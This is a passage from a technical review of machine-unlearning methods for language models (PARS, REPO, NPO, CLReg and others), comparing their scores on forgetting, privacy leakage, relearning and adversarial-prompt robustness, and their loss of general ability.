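Before relearning, PARS does about as well as the other strong methods. The PARS paper leaves out the retrained model, which never read the forgotten news, but *MUSE* reports its scores as 20.8 for verbatim recall and 33.1 for questions. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of experiments started from slightly different models. The PARS model scores higher than the retrained model on questions, at 40.1, which suggests that PARS removed too little knowledge. Its verbatim recall of 0.9 is far too low, because any sensible continuation of a news article shares some words with the real one, so PARS has also removed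 too much of the model's ability to write ordinary news prose.

### Scores low enough to give the forget set away

The overshoot is larger on membership inference, where PARS scores −104.6 on TOFU's forget set. A score this extreme would let an attacker with a list of candidate texts identify the forgotten ones.

*MUSE* counts such an overshoot as leakage by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen forget article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen article it never trained on. The leakage is then

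$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}},$$

and the best value is zero. For the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. It can differ from one half because the two sets of articles may differ slightly in themselves, and the formula corrects for that.

The original news model has a PrivLeak of −99.8%, so the forget articles almost always look more familiar. After NPO with ordinary training on retain text, the pair of losses that PARS builds on, PrivLeak is 105.8%. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, so the forget articles almost always look less familiar. An attacker can pick them out in both cases, using the opposite rule after unlearning. Gradient ascent without a retain loss came closest to the target, at 5.2%, but that model scored zero on questions about the retain set.

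The harm depends on what the forget set contains. If a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model, an extreme score on that record can tie the patient to the disease, which the removal was supposed to prevent. The trace can also be specific to the forgotten data, as in the experiments of *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), where questions in the forget set carried a stronger signature of forgetting than related questions outside it.

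An attacker may not need candidate texts to learn that unlearning took place. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to recognise unlearned models from their outputs. Its accuracy was above 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and larger models were easier to detect. The REPO paper has no membership test, and the usual kind wouldn't apply because REPO's toxic continuations were never in GPT-2's training data. However, their perplexity roughly quadrupled, which could reveal what kind of text the developer had targeted.

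### Relearning after PARS

On TOFU, brief fine-tuning on forget examples removes the lead that PARS gained over NPO by adding decoders. PARS's score rises from 13.0 to 20.4, while NPO's rises from 18.6 to the same level.

PARS does better on the news articles. After relearning, its verbatim recall is 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the next best method, and its score on questions is also the lowest. The text of the PARS paper reports improvements over SAM of 61% for verbatim recall and 19% for questions. But the scores in its table, which this report uses, work out to 35% for recall (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10% for questions (from 50.1 to 45.3).

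SAM is the natural rival because it trains a model specifically to resist relearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, showed that one pass over as few as 20 forget examples could reverse NPO on WMDP's biology questions. They proposed sharpness-aware minimization as a defence. With a step of size $\rho$ in the weights, it approximately minimises

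$$L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)\|,$$

which penalises solutions where a small change in the weights would sharply raise the forget loss. PARS has no such term and still beats SAM on the news articles. But SAM gained almost nothing there over plain NPO (41.3 against 41.5 for verbatim recall), although Fan and colleagues found consistent gains in their own tests on MUSE and WMDP. A better-tuned SAM might have been harder to beat.

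Relearning can also make a model memorise text it hadn't memorised before. After relearning, models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO reproduce the news articles better than the original model did (73.2 and 78.9, compared with 56.3), and GradDiff also scores higher than the original on TOFU. These scores can't come only from recovering what the original model had memorised. The fine-tuning text came from the forget set used for scoring, so the model may have learned some of that text during fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on four fifths of their forget set and scoring the model on the rest.

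### Adversarial prompts against PARS

PARS also scores lowest under adversarial prompts, but on the news articles it only narrowly beats SAM, with 0.093 against 0.096. The original model, which was trained on the articles, scores just 0.175 in this test. Since the attack extracts so little even from that model, a low score after unlearning isn't strong evidence that the text was removed.

Other researchers have recovered much more forgotten information on TOFU with prompts written in plain language. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four fine-tuning methods, including NPO and RMU, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Several of the unlearned models scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's measure of similarity to a retrained model. Under adversarial questioning, however, between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses still leaked forgotten information, compared with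 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The test covered only 40 questions about two invented authors, and an automated judge decided what counted as a leak. When people checked ten of its decisions, they agreed with only seven, but the judge's errors alone cannot explain such a wide gap between the two kinds of score. PARS has not been tested this way.

### REPO under four kinds of pressure

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO against relearning on ten toxic continuations, relearning on benign ones, adversarial prompts, and removal of the activation direction that unlearning had introduced. The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, where the original GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

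| Model and test | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, no attack | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| Relearning, toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Relearning, benign examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.347 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Direction removal | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.525 | 0.335 |
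| Gemma-2B, no attack | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 | 0.356 | 0.412 |
| Relearning, toxic examples | 0.257 | 0.304 | 0.461 | 0.579 | 0.402 |
| Relearning, benign examples | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.453 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.472 | 0.358 | 0.428 |
| Direction removal | 0.217 | 0.248 | 0.442 | 0.357 | 0.415 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every row of the table. Relearning on toxic examples restores 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 medium, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. On Gemma-2B, it restores 15% for REPO and 25% for DPO. Still, ten examples from a set of more than 24,000 were enough to restore some of the toxicity that REPO had removed.

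REPO's advantage is less clear on the forget prompts, which come from the same data as the training pairs. On these prompts, relearning raises GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 0.053 after REPO, 0.056 after DPO and 0.059 after NPO. REPO still has the lowest final toxicity, at 0.169, but almost entirely because its toxicity was lower before relearning.

Relearning on benign text hardly affects REPO, but it doesn't affect the other methods either, which makes the result less impressive. In earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite, relearning on five retain examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, nearly the 64.4% it had before unlearning. In the REPO experiments, benign text restores none of the behaviour that RMU removed. Benign Wikipedia-style sentences probably have too little to do with insults for the test to be demanding. The paper gives the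 number of these sentences as 1,000 in the main text and 100 in the appendix. DPO's scores on Gemma-2B are identical for both kinds of relearning, on the forget prompts as well as on RealToxicityPrompts, which could be a copying error.

REPO's most striking result is on GPT-2 medium, where adversarial prompts raise its toxicity score by 0.002 but nearly triple DPO's. The search for these prompts also used the original model, so the tester had more access than most attackers would. A failed search can mean that no effective prompt exists or that this search couldn't find one, and only testing a variety of attacks could distinguish the two. On Gemma-2B, the same test raises no method's score by more than 0.033, so REPO's resistance there is weak evidence for the method.

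Direction removal is the least favourable test for REPO. It changes no weights and only cancels a shift in the hidden states, yet it restores a third of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 medium. After the test, toxicity is 0.308 with REPO and 0.315 with DPO, practically the same. This suggests that REPO did not erase the information needed to continue a toxic text. On Gemma-2B, direction removal has almost no effect on any method. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which it had a stronger effect, completely restoring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, to 64.7% against an original 64.4%.

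### Distance from the original weights

REPO's resistance to relearning may come from its larger weight changes rather than from matched hidden states. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite research in which unlearned models resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original. They treat this as support for their results, but it could also explain the resistance without hidden-state matching. Brief fine-tuning can move the weights only a short way, so a model that starts further from the original may just need longer fine-tuning to return.

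The learning rates give a little evidence against the simplest form of this idea. On GPT-2 medium, RMU used the same learning rate as REPO and circuit breakers used one ten times higher, but both regained a larger share of the toxicity they had removed than REPO did. A high learning rate is therefore not enough to prevent toxicity from returning. How far the weights move may still matter, but the paper compares weight changes only for REPO, DPO and NPO.

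One useful experiment would be to train a model with DPO until its weights have moved as far as they do with REPO, then repeat the relearning test. Another would be to continue relearning until the scores level off, which would show whether unlearning removed the behaviour or only delayed its return. On GPT-2 small, REPO kept its lead over DPO and NPO after relearning on up to 50 toxic examples, which is still very little training.

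### Why relearning is so quick

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directions in which hidden activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variance, and they found that unlearning mainly changes the activations along these. Relearning then reverses the change there first, often by more than 90%. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that relearning undoes along direction $k$ is about

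$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps undoes 3%.

They therefore made RMU ignore the dominant directions. On its own, this barely helped. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions returned to 53.9% after relearning, compared with 54.6% without it. Combined with a technique that also filters the gradients, it limited accuracy after relearning to 43.3%. Nobody has measured which directions REPO and PARS change. Neither method's loss favours low-variance directions, so this theory gives no particular reason to expect either method to resist relearning.

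*An Illusion of Unlearning?* points to a related cause in classifiers. Many methods seem to work mainly by misaligning the last layer's features with the output layer, but the features still separate the classes. Fine-tuning then only has to realign the features with the output layer.

### Resistance through collapse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance to about its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. They consider irreversible forgetting useful only if the loss is limited to the forget set.

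Their experiments on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B show why this condition matters. The original model predicted tokens of the forget set with 78.9% accuracy. Gradient ascent over 100 successive removal requests lowered this to 9.1% at one learning rate, and relearning brought it back to 80.0%. At a learning rate six times higher, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%. However, accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero and recovered only to 1.8%, so forget-set accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of success.

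*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same pattern in 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Models that had changed mainly on the forget topic regained a lot of accuracy on WMDP (27 percentage points for RMU). Those that had changed everywhere regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

REPO's predictions on benign text stayed close to the original model's, so it doesn't fit the description of a collapsed model. If its resistance held up under longer relearning, its forgetting would be both targeted and irreversible. In the final, 2026 version of their study, Xu and colleagues call this outcome "exceptionally challenging" and identify a single case that seems to achieve it.

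### Tests that supply the answer

All these attacks could make unlearning look worse than it is, because the adversarial prompt could in principle supply the answers itself. Feng and colleagues calculated that a prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, while specifying the correct answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions takes about 1,430. They also used a model that had overfitted the test questions to construct a prompt that raised an ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The Llama model had not undergone unlearning, so the prompt can't have revived suppressed knowledge.

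The answer format also affects how much knowledge appears to have returned. Under one adversarial prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions, but only 26.3% of its answers were correct when it had to write them out. Relearning showed a similar gap, especially after NPO.

REPO's tests avoid the problem of format because they score freely written text, but the adversarial prompts can still add toxicity of their own. After DPO, the model's toxicity under these prompts is 0.660, well above the original model's 0.513, so the prompts must have done more than undo DPO. Applying the same kind of attack to the original model would show how much toxicity the prompts add.

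The right control for relearning is a model retrained without the forget set and then given the same fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this control on TOFU. Models unlearned with its proposed method relearned the forget set more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than the retrained model, which suggests that some knowledge remained. The same control would be straightforward for PARS. For REPO, it would require training a language model on non-toxic text, which would be expensive even at the size of GPT-2 medium.

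## Loss of general ability, and what prevents it

Adversarial matching removes the features that let a discriminator distinguish forget text from retain text, and harmless tasks may depend on the same features. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state tracks anger. It helps a discriminator recognise toxic text, but the model also uses it to continue a quarrel in a play. If training makes that coordinate the same for toxic text and for the encyclopedia articles used as retain text, the model gets worse at writing the play. The retain loss opposes this change only as far as the coordinate helps predict the retain text, and it helps little there because encyclopedia articles rarely express anger.

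In the extreme case, the model gives every text the same hidden state. Forget and retain states then match perfectly, but the model outputs the same probabilities whatever it reads. Zhao and colleagues use such a constant map as their simplest example of matched domains that are useless for prediction. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say that REPO's anchoring loss, which penalises departures from the original predictions on benign text, prevents this "trivial collapse". A complete collapse would make this loss very large, but a partial collapse that affects only features the benign training text doesn't use would not increase it.

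### The error that matching forces

Even without a collapse, matching forces some error when two kinds of text continue differently, and Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the total. Let $Y_r$ and $Y_f$ be the distributions of the true next token in retain and forget text, $Z_r$ and $Z_f$ the distributions of the hidden states, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_f$ the shares of tokens that the model predicts wrongly. If $d(Y_r,Y_f) \ge d(Z_r,Z_f)$, then

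$$\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_f \ge \tfrac12\big(d(Y_r,Y_f) - d(Z_r,Z_f)\big)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits so that its maximum is 1.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for $d$ to go from $Y_r$ to $Y_f$ in three steps: from the true tokens in retain text to the predicted tokens in retain text, then to the predicted tokens in forget text, and finally to the true tokens in forget text. The first distance is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ and the last is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_f}$. The middle distance is at most $d(Z_r,Z_f)$, because the same output head processes both sets of states. So $\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_f}$ is at least $d(Y_r,Y_f)-d(Z_r,Z_f)$, and squaring gives the bound.

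The original theorem covers two labels, each fully determined by the input. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any number of labels and to inputs that can have more than one label. Applying the theorem to language models requires both extensions, because the same text can continue with many different tokens.

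Suppose retain text always continues with "a" and forget text always with "b". Then $d(Y_r,Y_f)$ is 1, which implies a total error of at least one half if the states match. The actual minimum is 1, because a model with matched states predicts "a" for the same share $s$ of tokens in both sets. It is therefore wrong on $1-s$ of the retain tokens and at least $s$ of the forget tokens. Any division of the error is possible, including $s = 1$, where the model makes no mistakes on retain text and is always wrong on forget text. The anchoring loss favours this last division, which is the goal of unlearning.

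The gap between one half and 1 shows that the bound is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In their example with two shifted intervals, both labels are equally common in both domains, so the bound is zero, but the total error is 1.

For real text, the bound is weak. If insults make up 10% of the tokens in toxic text and 0.1% in benign text, the total error must be at least 2.4% according to the bound, or 9.9% if counted directly, as in the example with "a" and "b". Language models already mispredict far more tokens than that, so a model could satisfy both limits without any new mistakes. The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable when the two kinds of text differ sharply, but it doesn't specify which kind the error occurs on or imply that matching must harm performance on retain text.

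For domain adaptation, Tachet des Combes and colleagues recommend matching hidden states separately for each label, which removes the conflict. A discriminator for toxic text would then compare only states that precede the same word. Doing this for every word would defeat the purpose of unlearning, because the model could still predict insults accurately after toxic text. It might suit harmless words, whose predictions REPO does not need to change.

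### Benign text that resembles the forget set

The anchoring loss prevents errors on the benign text it trains on, and on other text only if the training generalises. A news report that quotes an insult, or an article on the history of a slur, probably has hidden states close to those of toxic text. Weight changes that move the toxic states will tend to move these states too, and no term in REPO's loss penalises that movement. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report no test on such text.

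Experiments with other unlearning methods suggest that the risk is real. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SUITE, a test that measures what a model still knows at various distances from a topic it was made to forget. When that topic is the Challenger disaster, the closest questions the model should still be able to answer are about other facts about the space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Others share only a word with the topic, such as one asking which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

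The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training on a simpler dataset, whose retain questions cover only related topics. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ train the model to refuse forget questions while keeping its outputs on retain questions close to the original model's.

| Method | Training on retain text | Same shuttle | Shared word only | Distant topics | General knowledge |
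|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 44.0 | 70.0 | 47.6 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | Correct answers | 0.0 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 64.0 |
| NPO | Correct answers | 16.0 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | Correct answers | 12.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | Match to original | 0.0 | 56.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 |
| JensUn | Match to original | 0.0 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 88.0 |
| JensUn++ | Match to original | 0.0 | 70.0 | 43.2 | 87.0 |

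Peleg and colleagues conclude that methods that train on the correct retain answers lose more general ability than methods that match the original model. This holds for distant topics, but the order reverses for questions about the shuttle itself, where all three matching methods fall to zero while NPO and PDU keep some knowledge. Matching the original model evidently protects only what the retain set represents. RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored the word in lower case, so it had learned to detect the capitalised spelling rather than the topic.

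In some cases, better retain data helped more than a better loss. When the training set also included questions about the shuttle, questions with shared words and questions with similar phrasing, GradDiff's average over all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. JensUn++ rose from 47.1% to 50.5%. NPO fell from 40.8% to 39.8%, though it forgot far more of the topic than before.

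None of these methods uses a discriminator, but the lesson should also apply to REPO. Adding benign text with offensive words to its retain set would leave the discriminator fewer features other than toxicity to use, and would apply the anchoring loss to the kind of text where errors are most likely.

### Cross-entropy and anchoring on GPT-2 small

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured general ability mainly on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They reported perplexity and an F1 score, which measures how many words a generated continuation shares with the real one. The table gives both scores for REPO and the two simpler objectives they tried on GPT-2 small.

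| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.0 | 0.193 |
| Cross-entropy on benign text only | 45.8 | 0.186 |
| SURE-style objective | 34.0 | 0.187 |
| REPO | 28.2 | 0.193 |

According to the paper's text, cross-entropy raised perplexity from 28 to 34. But the table lists 34.0 for the SURE-style objective, so the number in the text probably comes from the wrong row. Elsewhere, the paper reports a perplexity of 23.6 for REPO on this model, which matches neither figure.

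The worst damage comes from the run without an adversary, so the retain loss itself must have caused it. A likely reason is that GPT-2 produced the benign text by always choosing its most probable token. Cross-entropy on such text teaches the model to be more certain of its first choice. Suppose the original model gives its first choice a probability of 0.4, and real text follows that choice 40% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.8 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the average loss on real text changes by

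$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38 \text{ nats},$$

which multiplies perplexity by about 1.47. The measured increase in the cross-entropy run was a factor of 1.63.

The anchoring loss compares whole probability distributions, so it penalises a rise in the top token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, even on text that always uses the most likely token. REPO can therefore use the model's own output as retain text without making the model overconfident.

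The table is weaker evidence that anchoring counteracts the discriminator. Testing this would take two more runs with REPO's discriminator, one with no retain loss, to see whether the model collapses, and one with cross-entropy. The SURE-style run comes closest to the second, but it also differs from REPO in its comparison set. Its perplexity is lower than with cross-entropy alone, perhaps because cross-entropy had less weight in an objective that included a discriminator. Using a stronger discriminator did no measurable harm, since perplexity was 28.3 with a linear discriminator and 28.2 with the usual two-layer one.

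### What perplexity and MMLU miss

WikiText is a favourable test for REPO because the prompts in REPO's training pairs also come from WikiText, so the anchoring loss acts on the same kind of text that the perplexity test uses. The test could miss a loss of ability in fiction, dialogue or informal writing. The F1 score is even less sensitive. In the cross-entropy run it fell by only 0.007 while perplexity rose by 63%, so REPO's unchanged F1 is weak evidence that the model kept its general ability.

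Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Accuracy was 0.418 before unlearning, 0.422 after REPO, and between 0.411 and 0.423 after the other four methods. REPO didn't cause broad damage to this model's factual knowledge. But Gemma-2B's original score was not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the test hardly distinguishes between methods that affect the model in very different ways.

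A model's MMLU score can also stay flat while the model loses some of its knowledge near the forget topic. Peleg and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget four topics one after another. With NPO, its MMLU score went from 58.0 to 58.2, but its accuracy on the questions closest to the forget topics fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. With JensUn++ and the same training data, its MMLU score was 57.8 and its accuracy on the closest questions was 38.7%.

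Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses systematically in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly, and the forget set doesn't answer. They ran two tests on four methods, including NPO and RMU. One test covered questions near the forget set, which a language model wrote by turning keywords from the harmful examples into harmless questions. The unlearned model's answers to as many as 75.2% of these questions received the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

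For more distant questions, the team used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompts that the unlearned model would answer badly. The share of answers given the lowest grade reached 98.7%, but the team had kept only prompts that already produced gibberish during the search. The result therefore shows that many such prompts exist, but doesn't show that an ordinary user would often encounter one. Adding the discovered questions to the retain set repaired some holes but opened new ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of hidden loss in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images.

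The reinforcement learning search would suit REPO well because it uses only the model's answers and doesn't require guessing which features the discriminator removed.

### How much of PARS's loss comes from NPO

PARS poses its own risk to performance on retain text, because its decoders predict common words as well as names and dates. The model can therefore raise the decoders' loss by discarding features used for ordinary grammar, and only the retain loss protects those features.

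Reisizadeh and colleagues measured knowledge of the retain set in MUSE's news articles by asking questions about it. The original LLaMA2-7B scored 55.2 and PARS scored 41.7, a loss of about a quarter. NPO alone scored 41.8. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the NPO base accounts for nearly all the loss and the decoders for 0.1 points of it.

The comparison can't quite establish this, because the two runs may have used different weights for the retain loss. Running PARS with only the decoder term switched off would settle the question. NPO's own loss function may not be the cause either. GradDiff, which doesn't use it, scored 42.0, and the other three methods scored between 40.3 and 42.6. All these methods used a forget set of news articles that resemble the retain articles in style and vocabulary. A retrained model would still have trained on every retain article, so the deletion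 request doesn't in itself require such a drop in score.

On TOFU, by contrast, PARS raised accuracy on the retain questions from 30.9% to 34.7%. GradDiff and RMU raised it slightly more, to 35.0% and 35.4%, while NPO lowered it to 29.6%. Forgetting some authors doesn't normally teach a model about others, so the gains probably come from the retain loss, which trains the model further on the retain answers and has a weight of 6 in PARS. If so, scores above the original are weak evidence about general ability. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no perplexity on unrelated text and no MMLU score, so the effect of PARS outside the two retain sets is unknown.

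### Pushing the two sets apart

Some methods from 2026 protect retained knowledge by separating hidden states rather than matching them. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning damages retained knowledge when forget and retain states overlap, because a change to one disturbs the other. Their method, CLReg, separates the two so that a forget loss can act on the forget states alone.

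CLReg averages the hidden states of each text into a vector $z$ and compares vectors by cosine similarity $s$. For a forget text $z_f$, a paraphrase of it $z_f^+$ and a retain text $z_r$, the loss is

$$-2\tau\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(z_f,z_f^+)-s(z_f,z_r)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. It falls as the forget text moves towards its paraphrase and away from the retain text. The method compares every forget text with 32 retain texts and adds the result to an existing objective such as NPO or SimNPO. *KUDA* (2026) follows a related idea, pushing forget states away from their own original positions instead of away from retain states.

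The joint-error bound helps explain the appeal of separating the two sets of states. If they don't overlap at all, $d(Z_r,Z_f)$ is 1 and the theorem forces no error on either side. But the head can then keep predicting the forget text perfectly, so separation removes nothing by itself and depends on the forget loss to change the output.

Tang and Khanna tested CLReg with five base methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A combined score for forgetting and retention improved in all 25 comparisons. On TOFU, the utility score rose in all ten cases, for example from 0.673 to 0.698 when they added CLReg to SimNPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. On MUSE, retain knowledge rose in five cases and fell in five. On the news articles, CLReg cut SimNPO's overlap measure by 88%, but retain knowledge fell from 47.8 to 42.4, which contradicts the paper's statement that the reduction in overlap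 came without a loss of retained knowledge. The combined score still improved because the model forgot much more.

Separation also makes forget text easy to recognise for anyone who can read the hidden states, whereas SURE aims to make forget examples look like unseen ones. Forget text can also be recognisable from the outputs. On the news articles, adding CLReg moved SimNPO's PrivLeak from −90.6 to 88.7, so forget articles that had looked too familiar now looked too unfamiliar. But on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model, SimNPO's PrivLeak improved from −62.0 to −3.7.

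Published scores don't show which strategy works best. PARS and CLReg were both tested with LLaMA2-7B on MUSE's news articles, but the papers report different retain knowledge scores for the SimNPO baseline, 40.3 in one and 47.8 in the other. This gap is larger than the one to be explained in either paper. REPO and CLReg share no benchmark.

A fair test would use the same model, forget loss and retain loss for both strategies, adding either a discriminator that pulls forget states towards retain states or a contrastive term that pushes them away. After tuning both versions to forget equally well, the experimenters would compare their accuracy on questions at increasing distances from the forget topic. If overlap endangers retained knowledge, separation should have its largest accuracy advantage on the closest questions. New probes, relearning and membership tests on hidden states would show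 other drawbacks of each strategy. On TOFU, the experimenters could also measure the distance between forget and retain states in a model retrained without the forget data. If the states overlap there, strong separation moves the unlearned model away from its target even when it preserves more knowledge.
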